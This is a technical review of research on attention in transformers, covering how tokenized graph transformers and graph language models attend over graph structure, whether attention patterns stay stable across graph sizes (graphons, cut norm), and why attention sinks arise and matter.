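*Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced TokenGT (Tokenized Graph Transformer), a standard way to represent a graph as tokens for a transformer. Each node gets an identifier, which is a vector of length 1 at right angles to every other node's identifier. A node's token contains the node's identifier twice, and an edge's token contains the identifiers of the two nodes it connects. A learned label marks each token as a node or an edge.

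Take a graph of three nodes in a row, a–b–c:

| Token | First identifier | Second identifier | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Node |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Node |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | Node |
| a–b | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Edge |
| b–c | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Edge |

The dot product of the identifiers in an edge token with those in a node token is 1 if the edge touches the node and 0 otherwise. For token a–b, it is 1 with a and b, and 0 with c. If a head multiplies these products by 5 and ignores edge tokens, a–b gives an attention weight of 0.498 to each of its ends and 0.003 to c.

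However, the product of tokens a and b is 0, the same as for a and c, even though only a and b are neighbours. With random identifiers like these, the first layer can match edges to nodes but can't match nodes to their neighbours. Node a first has to attend to token a–b and copy b's identifier from it. From the second layer on, a can use that identifier to attend to b. An analyst should therefore compare first-layer attention with the table of which edges touch which nodes, and compare only later layers with the table of neighbours.

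Kim and colleagues also used eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian as identifiers, which worked better than random ones. The eigenvectors already contain information about the distance between nodes, so attention between neighbours could arise without the model reading the edge tokens.

### A head that follows the edges

In *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) trained a model of this kind, based on the encoder of the text transformer T5, to count a node's edges (its degree), decide whether a node belongs to a ring, and predict the length of the shortest path between two nodes. They inspected attention maps by hand, used activation patching and ablation, and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a quantity from the residual stream.

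Probes could read degree-like features after only a few layers, and the model used these features directly to count edges. For both the degree and ring tasks, probe accuracy at each layer tracked the effect of ablating that layer.

In the ring task, the model gathers evidence that nodes are *not* in a ring instead of tracing cycles, so someone who searched the attention maps for cycles could miss how it answers. Degree provides some of that evidence, because a node with a single edge can't be in a ring. A rule based only on such dead ends would fail on a chain that joins two rings, since every node in the chain has two edges but none is in a ring.

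The evidence that an attention pattern matters is strongest for shortest paths. Activation patching supported a sequence in which early heads assemble local connections, a single head in the middle of the network uses them, and later layers refine a representation of distance. One abstract of *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* calls the middle head an adjacency-copy head, while another describes it as doing something resembling selecting a breadth-first search tree. Such a tree keeps one shortest route from a starting node to each of the others. In a triangle, copying adjacency would reproduce all three edges, but the tree would contain only two. Patching can show that the predicted distance depends on this head without showing which of the two operations the head performs.

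Heads that were only weakly tuned when nodes always appeared in the same order developed distinct roles when the researchers shuffled the order during training. A graph has no inherent order, but the transformer reads it as a list of tokens. If the order of that list is fixed, a head may be able to rely on position, for example by attending to the previous token when neighbours usually appear next to each other. The same architecture can therefore produce a clear or a blurred attention graph for the same task, depending on how the nodes are ordered in the training data.

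*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) had found a similar sequence in a six-layer model that reads a tree as a list of edges and finds a path through it. The model first gathers the two nodes of each edge at one position. "Deduction heads" in successive layers then climb the tree one edge at a time, so six layers can cover five edges. For longer paths, the model climbs from several nodes in parallel. This account also has correlational and causal support.

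### Graph tokens in language models

A graph language model turns a graph into vectors called graph tokens and inserts them among the words of a prompt. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two such models on citation networks, both built on the open chat model Vicuna-7B. LLaGA uses 111 token positions, with one for the paper in question, up to ten for its neighbours, and up to ten for the neighbours of each of those. Padding tokens fill the empty positions. TEA-GLM uses a GNN to compress the whole neighbourhood into five tokens.

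In ordinary text, attention sinks often have extremely large values in a few coordinates of their vectors. The researchers defined graph sink tokens by these values instead of by the attention they receive. A token counts as a sink if one of a few chosen coordinates reaches 15 after a normalisation that brings typical coordinates to about 1. Coordinate 1512 was prominent in both designs. The researchers suggest that this comes from processing graph tokens, but both designs use Vicuna-7B, so it could also come from the language model.

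The sinks mostly appeared early in the sequence. In LLaGA, the two strongest were always padding tokens, and the token for the paper itself was never a sink. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were usually the first two tokens, but the last three often received more attention, so a strongly activated token did not necessarily receive strong attention.

To test whether the sinks mattered, the researchers removed the two strongest, swapped two sinks with two other random tokens, or moved the two strongest to the front. As a control, they removed two random tokens that were not sinks. The table gives the paper classification accuracy in per cent.

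| Intervention | LLaGA: Arxiv | LLaGA: Cora | LLaGA: PubMed | TEA-GLM: Arxiv | TEA-GLM: Cora | TEA-GLM: PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 83.7 |
| Remove two sinks | 77.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 56.7 | 13.0 | 83.7 |
| Remove two others | 74.4 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 44.4 | 12.8 | 83.4 |
| Swap | 76.6 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 56.4 | 12.9 | 83.3 |
| Move to front | 77.0 | 87.6 | 95.0 | – | – | – |

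Removing the strongest sinks never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The large drops in the control are harder to interpret. Papers in Cora have about four neighbours on average, so most of LLaGA's 111 places hold padding, and two random tokens will often contain no neighbour. Removing a token also shifts every token after it, but so does removing an early sink. The table is good evidence that the strongest sinks are dispensable, but weaker evidence that the other tokens matter because of the graph information they contain.

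The contrast mostly disappears when the models predict whether two papers are linked. For TEA-GLM on Cora, removing the sinks lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 4.5 for removing other tokens. On PubMed, removing the sinks lowered accuracy slightly more than removing other tokens did.

Other tokens may also take over a removed sink's role. When the researchers removed every sink from LLaGA, new ones appeared across the sequence, but this rarely happened in TEA-GLM. LLaGA can therefore work without particular sinks, but it may still need some tokens to act as sinks. Attention to LLaGA's strongest sinks was also higher when the template held fewer real neighbours, so it partly reflected how empty the template was.

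In TEA-GLM, the control comes close to removing the most-attended tokens, although the researchers did not design it to do so. The first two of the model's five tokens are usually the sinks, so the control removes two of the three that tend to receive more attention. Removing them lowered performance by 12 points on Arxiv, the dataset the model was trained on, and by almost nothing on PubMed. The model depended on this attention pattern more on Arxiv, although the pattern was similar on both datasets.

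Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, offer a likely reason. They altered the edges around each paper to do as much damage as possible. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 23.6% for an ordinary graph convolutional network and from 92.1% to 60.3% for LLaGA, but only from 79.5% to 79.2% for TEA-GLM. TEA-GLM also reads the paper's own text, which seems to be enough for most of its answers. GraphGPT, which also reads the text, fell only from 80.7% to 80.5%, even though the researchers found that it attends to its graph tokens in early, middle and late layers.

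### Changing the graph and the attention window

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, tested whether a language model's attention follows the graph. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on prompts containing a central node, its eight neighbours and eight neighbours of each of those, for a total of 73 nodes. Besides WikiCS and PubMed, they used Amazon-Ratings, which links products that people often buy together, and Roman-Empire, which links words by grammatical dependency. The task in Roman-Empire is to predict each word's syntactic role.

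They expected nodes to attend most to the central node and less to nodes further away. Instead, attention among the nodes depended on their position in the list, often in a U shape with a sharp rise at the end. Attention from the prompt's words to the nodes was closer to what they expected, with direct neighbours receiving more than the second-hop nodes around them. Some attention maps also had a bright diagonal away from the main one, which they call a "Skewed Line Sink". It means that nodes attend to whatever is a fixed number of places away, so in a regular 8-by-8 template it may reflect the layout more than the graph.

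These patterns depart from an ideal that the researchers chose, and an accurate model need not attend that way. They therefore also changed the graph itself and measured accuracy, in per cent:

| Change | WikiCS | PubMed | Amazon-Ratings | Roman-Empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 83.7 | 44.9 | 80.9 |
| Swap second-hop groups between neighbours | 78.5 | 83.6 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| Shuffle nodes between the two hops | 76.7 | 77.0 | 39.8 | 62.9 |
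| Substitute unrelated nodes | 70.8 | 78.4 | 39.1 | 57.8 |

Changing which neighbour a second-hop node belonged to barely affected accuracy on WikiCS and PubMed. The same change lowered accuracy on Amazon-Ratings, but not with two other language models, Vicuna and Llama 3. Moving nodes between the hops lowered accuracy on all four datasets, so the models used some structural information, most of all on Roman-Empire.

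Guan and colleagues report that fine-tuning increased the attention from neighbours to the central node on Roman-Empire and reduced it on datasets where the model made little use of structure. This suggests that attention and dependence on the graph are correlated across datasets. But when the researchers substituted unrelated nodes on Roman-Empire, accuracy fell by 23 points while the average attention from each of the eight neighbour positions to the central node stayed the same to three decimal places. The averages seem to depend on positions in the template rather than on which nodes fill them.

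The researchers also limited how far each node could attend. With a window of one hop, a node attends only to its direct neighbours, while a window of four hops covers the whole sample. In a full sample, only 72 of the 2,628 pairs of nodes are neighbours, so the one-hop window removes about 97% of the attention edges between nodes.

Applying this window to a model trained with the full one works like an attention knockout. Accuracy rose slightly on WikiCS, from 77.5% to 77.9%, but fell from 80.7% to 79.7% on Roman-Empire and from 45.2% to 43.0% on Amazon-Ratings. Most attention between distant nodes was therefore unnecessary, perhaps because the window limits only attention between nodes, so the prompt's later words can still attend to all of them. Adding edges did more harm. Accuracy fell to 61.0% when nodes in the WikiCS model could also attend to later nodes, which the causal mask had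 prevented during training.

When Guan and colleagues used the same window for training and testing, the full window never gave the highest accuracy. One hop was best on Roman-Empire (83.1%) and Amazon-Ratings (46.2%), two hops on WikiCS (78.9%) and three on PubMed (83.4%). They also conclude that training with two or three hops, rather than the full window, improves a model that later runs with the full window. That holds on Roman-Empire, where accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.7% with two hops and 81.8% with three. On WikiCS and Amazon-Ratings, training with three hops raised accuracy by 0.3 and 0.5 points, but training with two hops lowered it.

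### When attention patterns survived the tests

Interventions gave the strongest evidence that models use edge-following attention in the path-finding tasks, where the distance between two nodes depends only on the edges. A paper's topic often shows in its own words, so a language model can attend to graph tokens without needing them. Roman-Empire falls between these cases. Its linked words usually have different syntactic roles. Shuffling the hops lowered performance by 18 points, and restricting attention to direct neighbours during training improved it.

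How much a task requires the edges may therefore be a better guide to whether an attention pattern matters than how striking the pattern looks. But the studies also differ in their models, interventions and how they present the graph. For example, *When Graph Tokens Sink* chose tokens by activation, while Shin, Jeong and Han patched components inside the model.

How a graph is tokenized can also change which computations are practical. In *Lost in Tokenization*, Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer may need only a few layers for a task under one tokenization and many more under another. Random-walk tokens lose information however long the walks are, so a model can't always recover the graph from them. Tokens made from the graph's spectrum lose nothing but are poorly suited to local tasks. A head that copies edges may therefore be easy to learn when the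 edges are tokens and much harder in another format, even if the task is the same.

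## Whether attention graphs keep their shape as inputs grow

Guan and colleagues gave their language models a fixed template of 73 nodes, and the attention they measured depended partly on position in that template. In most graph datasets, the graphs vary in size. A head may process a protein with 20 nodes and then one with 600, so anyone describing the head with a single attention graph needs to know whether that graph keeps its shape. Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz tested this in *Attention Graphons* and found a stable pattern on most of their datasets. However, their statistical test is easy to pass, and stable attention scores don't guarantee stable predictions.

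### Graphons

Graphs of different sizes have matrices of different sizes, which can't be subtracted from each other. A graphon provides a common format. It is a function W(x, y) that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an edge weight, also between 0 and 1. Each input number stands for a kind of node. W(x, y) equals W(y, x) because the edges have no direction. A graph with n nodes can be generated by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each node and giving each pair of nodes the weight that W assigns to their numbers.

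Suppose there are two groups of nodes, with numbers below and above 0.5:

$$W(x,y)=\begin{cases}0.8 & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are in the same group}\\ 0.2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Graphs of 10 and 10,000 nodes from this graphon have the same shape, with strong edges within groups and weak edges between them. If all of a head's attention graphs came from one graphon, an analyst could learn about the head's attention on large inputs by studying small ones.

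### The cut norm

The researchers measure the difference between two graphons with the cut norm. Choose two sets of nodes, S and T, add up the differences in weight over all pairs with one node in each set, and divide by the number of pairs in the whole graph. The cut norm is the largest absolute value that any choice of S and T can give:

$$\lVert W_1-W_2\rVert_\square=\max_{S,\,T}\,\Big|\iint_{S\times T}\big(W_1(x,y)-W_2(x,y)\big)\,dx\,dy\Big|$$

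Here W₁ and W₂ are the two graphons, and S and T can be any parts of the interval from 0 to 1. A finite graph becomes a graphon if each of its n nodes takes up an equal share of that interval.

The two-group graphon differs from one that equals 0.5 everywhere by +0.3 within groups and −0.3 between them. If S and T are both the first group, they cover a quarter of the square, which gives 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. No other choice gives more, so the cut norm is 0.075. If the same differences were scattered at random over a large graph, they would almost cancel for every S and T, and the cut norm would be close to zero.

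The cut norm therefore detects differences between large groups and is barely affected by noise in single edges. For attention, this is also a weakness. Changing one entry of the matrix from 0 to 1 changes the cut norm by at most 1/n², or one millionth in a graph of 1,000 nodes. In Jin and colleagues' lookup tasks, the answer usually reached the final position along a single edge, and losing that edge would hardly change the cut norm.

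### From attention scores to a graphon

The researchers build their graphs from scores before softmax. After softmax, each row sums to 1, so the average entry in a matrix with n rows is 1/n. As n grows, every such graph approaches the graphon that is zero everywhere, whatever the model has learned. Multiplying the weights by n would keep the average at 1, but single entries could then grow without limit. On one synthetic dataset, the largest rescaled entry rose from 90 to 681 as the graphs grew from 128 to 1,024 nodes, while the largest score before softmax rose only from 42 to 53.

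Ordinary graphons have no direction, so the researchers average the scores from i to j and from j to i. They then subtract the overall average score and use the logistic function to squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. This function is reversible, so they can later turn a graphon back into scores and apply softmax. Four steps combine the graphs into one estimate:

1. Stretch every matrix to a common size by repeating rows and columns.
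2. Sort the nodes of each graph by degree.
3. Divide the sorted nodes into up to 64 blocks and average the weights within each pair of blocks.
4. Average the results over all the graphs.

The nodes of a graph have no natural order, so without sorting, the same pattern could look different in every graph. Chan and Airoldi (2014), in *A Consistent Histogram Estimator for Exchangeable Graph Models*, proved that a similar method recovers the graphon if a node's expected degree strictly increases or strictly decreases across the interval. The two-group graphon violates this condition. When the groups are equal in size, every node has the same expected degree, so sorting can't separate the groups. If the sorted list mixed the groups evenly, every block average would be about 0.5, and the estimate would look stable at every size but miss both groups.

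Deberaldini Netto and colleagues also sorted nodes by an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, which tends to separate loosely connected groups. The variance fell with size in nearly the same way, so their test results don't seem to depend on the sorting rule.

### Two variance bounds

Graphs from the same graphon still differ by chance, and small ones differ more. The researchers therefore derived limits on how much the distance between a sampled graph and its graphon can vary. Their general limit makes no assumptions about the graphon and uses the cut distance, which is the cut norm after the best possible reordering of the nodes:

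$$\text{Var}\le\frac{400}{\log n}+e^{-n/(2\log n)}$$

The distance can't exceed 1, so its variance can't either. But the limit falls below 1 only when log n exceeds 400, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁷³ nodes. As the researchers point out, any collection of graphs would therefore pass a test based on this limit.

The second limit assumes that the sorting has worked and that the graphon is smooth, meaning that similar kinds of node have similar edge weights. If the graphon's slope is bounded, the variance is then at most C/n for some constant C. The researchers didn't know C for any dataset, so they set it to 1 and rejected the hypothesis of a common graphon when the variance exceeded 1/n.

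This choice makes the threshold largely a convention. In the proof, C grows with the square of the graphon's slope. With the slope estimated for REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a collection of online discussion networks, C would be over 1,000 even if the sorting were perfect, and the limit at 1,024 nodes would again exceed 1. The proof is also about the distance between a graph and its own block averages, while the test uses the distance between each graph's block averages and the pooled estimate.

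### Which datasets passed

The main experiments used a graph transformer with one layer and one head, trained on eight real datasets and three synthetic ones. The real datasets contain molecules and proteins (MUTAG, NCI1, NCI109 and PROTEINS), social networks (COLLAB, IMDB-MULTI and REDDIT-MULTI-5K) and three-dimensional shapes (ModelNet10). On most of them, the variance fell as the graphs grew. It stayed below 1/n at every size on every dataset except REDDIT-MULTI-5K, where it exceeded 1/n at the two largest sizes. This conflicts with an appendix, which places the variance below 1/n on every benchmark. The estimated patterns differed visibly between datasets.

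Many of the graphs were small. The estimates covered graphs of 10 to 70 nodes for PROTEINS, 35 to 118 for COLLAB, and up to 1,024 for ModelNet10. The researchers also tested whether the variance fell steadily with size. They had only four sizes, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect decline gives a p-value of about 0.04.

Passing the test is weak evidence for a common graphon because the variance measures how much the graphs' distances from the pooled estimate differ, not how large those distances are. Suppose half the graphs had a weight of 0.4 everywhere and the other half 0.6. The pooled estimate would be 0.5, and every graph would be exactly 0.1 away from it. The variance would then be zero, and the graphs would pass the test even though they came from two different graphons.

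A head that attends almost evenly will also pass the test. If no graph is more than 0.06 from the pooled estimate, the variance can't reach the threshold even at 1,024 nodes. In a model trained on breadth-first search, the entries of the estimate averaged about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.008. If these entries were converted back into scores and put through softmax, most blocks would be within a few per cent of an even share of attention. The researchers acknowledge that nearly uniform attention can produce a low variance. They also found that the test passes when they restrict attention to the edges of a sparse input graph, although the attention graph then approaches an empty graph as n grows.

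A stable pattern can arise without training. In a one-layer model with fixed weights, the score between two nodes depends only on their input vectors. If large graphs contain the same mix of nodes as small ones, the scores will form a stable pattern even if the weights are random. Results on PROTEINS fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the node features with random noise, the variance changed by no more than about 1%, while the estimated pattern shifted by about 16%. On two synthetic datasets, however, replacing the features multiplied the variance by at least 380. The researchers compared trained attention with random matrices, but an untrained model would be a better control.

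### Accuracy on larger graphs

The study measures effects on predictions in its transfer experiment. The researchers trained models on synthetic graphs of 128 to 1,024 nodes and estimated each head's graphon. They then ran the models on graphs of 1,024 nodes, drawing attention scores from the graphon instead of computing them from queries and keys. They kept the trained value matrix. The models had to predict whether a node's hidden number x lay in the lower, middle or upper third of the interval.

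The loss of accuracy shrank as the training graphs grew, and it was smaller when the input graphs came from a smoother graphon. Transfer was poor on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, the only dataset to fail the stability test, where the relative loss stayed between 23% and 44% and did not shrink. This is consistent with the test measuring something useful, but it is a single case.

This experiment replaces the attention scores but doesn't isolate the effect of doing so. The reported loss is the gap between a model's accuracy on small graphs and on large ones, so it includes any harm from the change in size itself. A run with equal scores for all nodes would show whether the estimated pattern did better than no pattern. The synthetic task also suits the method because each node's class depends on its position in the graphon that generated the input.

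The smoothness of the estimated graphon did not predict accuracy well on real data. Across the three synthetic datasets, accuracy was lower when the graphon was steeper (a correlation of −0.999), but across the eight real datasets the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant.

*From Small to Large* (Alokhina and Li, 2025) studies the model's output directly. It proves that a transformer's output on n sampled nodes approaches its output on the continuous limit as n grows, provided that its positional encodings also converge. Part of the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(D+2)), where D is the dimension of the underlying data. For two-dimensional data, ten times as many nodes would reduce this part by less than half.

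Encodings based on random walks meet the condition, but shortest-path distances don't. In a large dense graph, almost any two nodes are one step apart if they share an edge and two if they don't, and whether they share one remains random however large the graph is. El and colleagues' biased model used shortest-path distances, so this guarantee wouldn't cover it.

The choice of encoding also matters in practice. Porras-Valenzuela, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings*, trained models on parts of large graphs and tested them on the whole. On one dataset, OGBN-MAG, a dense graph transformer with Laplacian eigenvectors did best when trained on about a quarter of the nodes, and its accuracy fell sharply as the training graph approached the test graph in size. This drop did not occur with encodings from a graph neural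 network.

### Stable scores and shrinking weights

Attention weights can change as the input grows, even if the scores keep the same pattern. Suppose one node scores 5 and all the others score 0. Softmax gives that node a weight of 0.91 among 16 nodes, 0.13 among 1,024 and 0.009 among 16,384. If instead a tenth of the nodes score 5, together they receive 94% of the attention at any input size. A stable graphon therefore preserves the attention received by a group that grows with the input, but not by a single node.

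In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. They trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax at test time raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%.

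In language models, attention weights can also stay similarly concentrated as inputs grow while retrieval fails. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. They measured entropy, which is higher when a token spreads its attention more evenly, and checked whether the models could retrieve a fact planted in the text. In the NSA and HiLS designs, each token attends to a limited number of blocks of text.

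| Model | Change in entropy from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | Retrieval at 8,000 tokens | Retrieval at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 | 100% | 75% |
| NSA | 0.22 | 89% | 25% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |

NSA's entropy was almost as stable as HiLS's, but NSA did worse than full attention, whose entropy changed most. As the texts grew, HiLS ranked a block containing the needed information first about as often as before, while NSA did this much less often.

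## Tokens that receive most of the attention: attention sinks

In many heads of language models, one token receives a large share of the attention from nearly every later position, even though softmax gives a token less weight as the text grows unless the token's score grows too. This is usually the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A sink is often the node with the highest in-degree in an attention graph, so a reader could mistake it for the most important word in the text.

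### The sink score

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure a sink by the average weight that a token receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{ik}$$

Here T is the number of tokens and k is the token's position. The score is the token's in-degree divided by the number of tokens that can attend to it. In "The dog barked loudly", the word "The" had an in-degree of 2.4, so its sink score is 0.6.

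Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token's score is above 0.3. The score tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models on texts of 64 tokens. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
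| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that sent an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token, and 83% in one layer. The models in the table date from 2019 to 2024, and some newer designs behave differently. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) notes that sinks don't appear in language models with gated attention, which lets a head reduce its own output.

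### What the causal mask explains

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. If we treat the attention weights as probabilities of stepping from one token to another, the first token is an absorbing state, meaning that a walk that reaches it never leaves.

Suppose three tokens attend evenly to everything they can see. After one layer, the first token's share of the last token's attention is 1/3, or 0.33. After two layers, it is

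$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 0.61$$

After ten layers, it is above 0.99. As with rollout, including the residual stream would slow this drift. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under a causal mask, each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as the number of layers grows.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calls this effect the true origin of attention sinks. But the effect arises from multiplying several layers together, whereas a sink is a heavy column in a single head's attention matrix. The same paper shows that with one layer of even attention, every token influences the last position equally. A head that attended evenly over 64 tokens would give the first token a sink score of only 0.07.

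The repeated-token test also shows that the mask alone is not enough to produce sinks. The mask doesn't change when a text repeats one token, yet the sinks vanish in three of the four models. Gu and colleagues prove that if a model doesn't add position vectors to its input, the repeated tokens have identical internal vectors, so a head can't distinguish the first copy from the others. GPT-2 does add position vectors, which probably explains why it kept most of its sinks.

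The mask does help determine *which* token becomes the sink. Xiao and colleagues point out that all later tokens can attend to the first one, so it is easy for training to give it this role. But when Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token in second or third place in every training text, that token became the sink instead. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the first token remains the sink if the fixed token comes after about the sixteenth position. Vision transformers have sinks without any causal mask. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the most-attended token in the image generator SD3 was almost never the first.

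### Attention that has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the model learns to put the excess attention on a token where it does little harm.

Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models with different attention functions. With softmax, 18% of heads had a sink. With a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately and does not constrain the total, only 0.4% did, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they rescaled the sigmoid scores so that each row summed to 1, 30% of heads had a sink. The constraint on the total therefore seems to matter more than the exponential in softmax. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unconstrained sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% but made predictions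 slightly worse.

In another experiment, they gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. Prediction loss hardly changed. When they gave the extra key a large value vector instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. The heads apparently needed a key they could attend to that would add almost nothing to their output.

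Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In one of these tasks, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero at every other position. If the head gave substantial weight to an ordinary token where the output should be zero, that token's value vector would have to be close to zero. But the head needs the same value vector to compute the average at the trigger. Only the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which has no content and isn't counted in the average, can have a value of zero without causing errors. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task must therefore put nearly all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger.

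For models with more layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention based on ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, solves the task without a sink because its weights don't have to sum to 1.

The task is artificial, but some real heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS, and a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

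### How training produces a sink

In Gu and colleagues' small models, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. They were weaker at low learning rates and disappeared with too little training data. A stronger penalty on large parameters raised the share of heads with sinks from 15% to 41%, until the penalty became too strong for the model to learn properly. Sinks appeared with all six ways of representing position that the researchers tried.

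In many trained models, a sink starts with a few extremely large coordinates in the first token's vector, which researchers call massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these in Llama 2 7B to the second layer's MLP. They stay in the residual stream until the second-to-last layer's MLP cancels them.

Before each attention layer, the model normalises every vector to a standard length. If two coordinates are 1,000 and the rest are around 1, the normalised vector is almost the same whatever the small coordinates were. The first token therefore gets nearly the same key in every text. Gu and colleagues found that this key is short but gets high scores because it points in a similar direction to most queries.

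Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this account by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The share of heads with a sink on that token, normally 85% to 100% after the early layers, fell to zero. The massive activations are therefore a cause of the sinks in this model. They aren't necessary in every model, because Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation and the sinks remained.

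Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also link sinks to compressed representations, meaning that a few directions account for most of the variation in the token vectors. Compression and sinks appeared in the same layers, when the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 or more. They prove that such growth must produce compression by their measure:

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

Here σ₁² is the squared length that the strongest direction accounts for, M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' vectors, and α (between 0 and 1) measures how closely those vectors align with the first. If the first vector has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. One direction then accounts for more than 99.9% of the total, however much the other 99 vectors differ in direction. The result is therefore weak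 evidence that the model has compressed the content of the text.

One of the researchers, Federico Barbero, argued earlier that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends tokens' vectors, and too much blending would make them alike, a problem that also affects deep graph neural networks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention was spread widely in early layers and became concentrated when the sinks appeared. This fits Barbero's argument, but a head with a strong sink has concentrated attention by definition. A better test would be whether the other tokens' vectors become more alike without the sinks.

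### Why a heavy edge can carry little and still matter

The value vector at a sink is usually small. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found it to be 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. Removing a sink can ruin a model even though its value vector is so small.

Xiao and colleagues discovered this while trying to save memory. When they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the original tokens' meaning hardly mattered. Other models depended on the first tokens much less. Falcon-7B, for example, had a perplexity of 17.9 without them and 12.1 with them.

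In the earlier example, a head gave weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens, which then contributed vectors of length 0.08 and 0.2. If the first token is a sink and the edge to it is cut, softmax raises the other token's weight to 1 and its contribution grows fivefold. The sink adds little itself, but its weight keeps the other contributions small. Cutting the edges to sinks in many heads at once therefore makes those heads add much larger vectors to the residual stream than they normally would. This may be why Geva and colleagues saw such a large effect when they cut the edge to the first position, regardless of which token was there.

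*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in vision transformers. For sinks with small value vectors, setting those vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations of the image. Removing the attention to the sink, or giving the sink an ordinary value vector, changed the representations much more.

Sink value vectors reduce a head's output through their direction as well as their small size. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that these vectors tend to point against the value vectors of meaningful tokens. If the directions in the example were exactly opposite, the output would have length 0.12 instead of 0.2.

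A trained model may depend on its sinks even though a model trained differently could work without them. Sun and colleagues report that sinks can be suppressed without making a model worse at predicting text, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' results for sigmoid attention. Intervening on the sinks of the trained SD3 model did not reduce image quality either.

### Sinks with large value vectors

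Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks in the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them did almost nothing. Those in the second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, a function Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

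Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero substantially changed the model's later representations, but replacing it with the value from another image's sink changed them much less. The tested sinks therefore seem to broadcast something close to a constant, not a summary of the image.

The two kinds of sink look the same in an attention graph, and a change that removes one kind can increase the other. When the researchers trained a vision transformer with gated attention, small-value sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. El and colleagues' reference nodes could be either kind.

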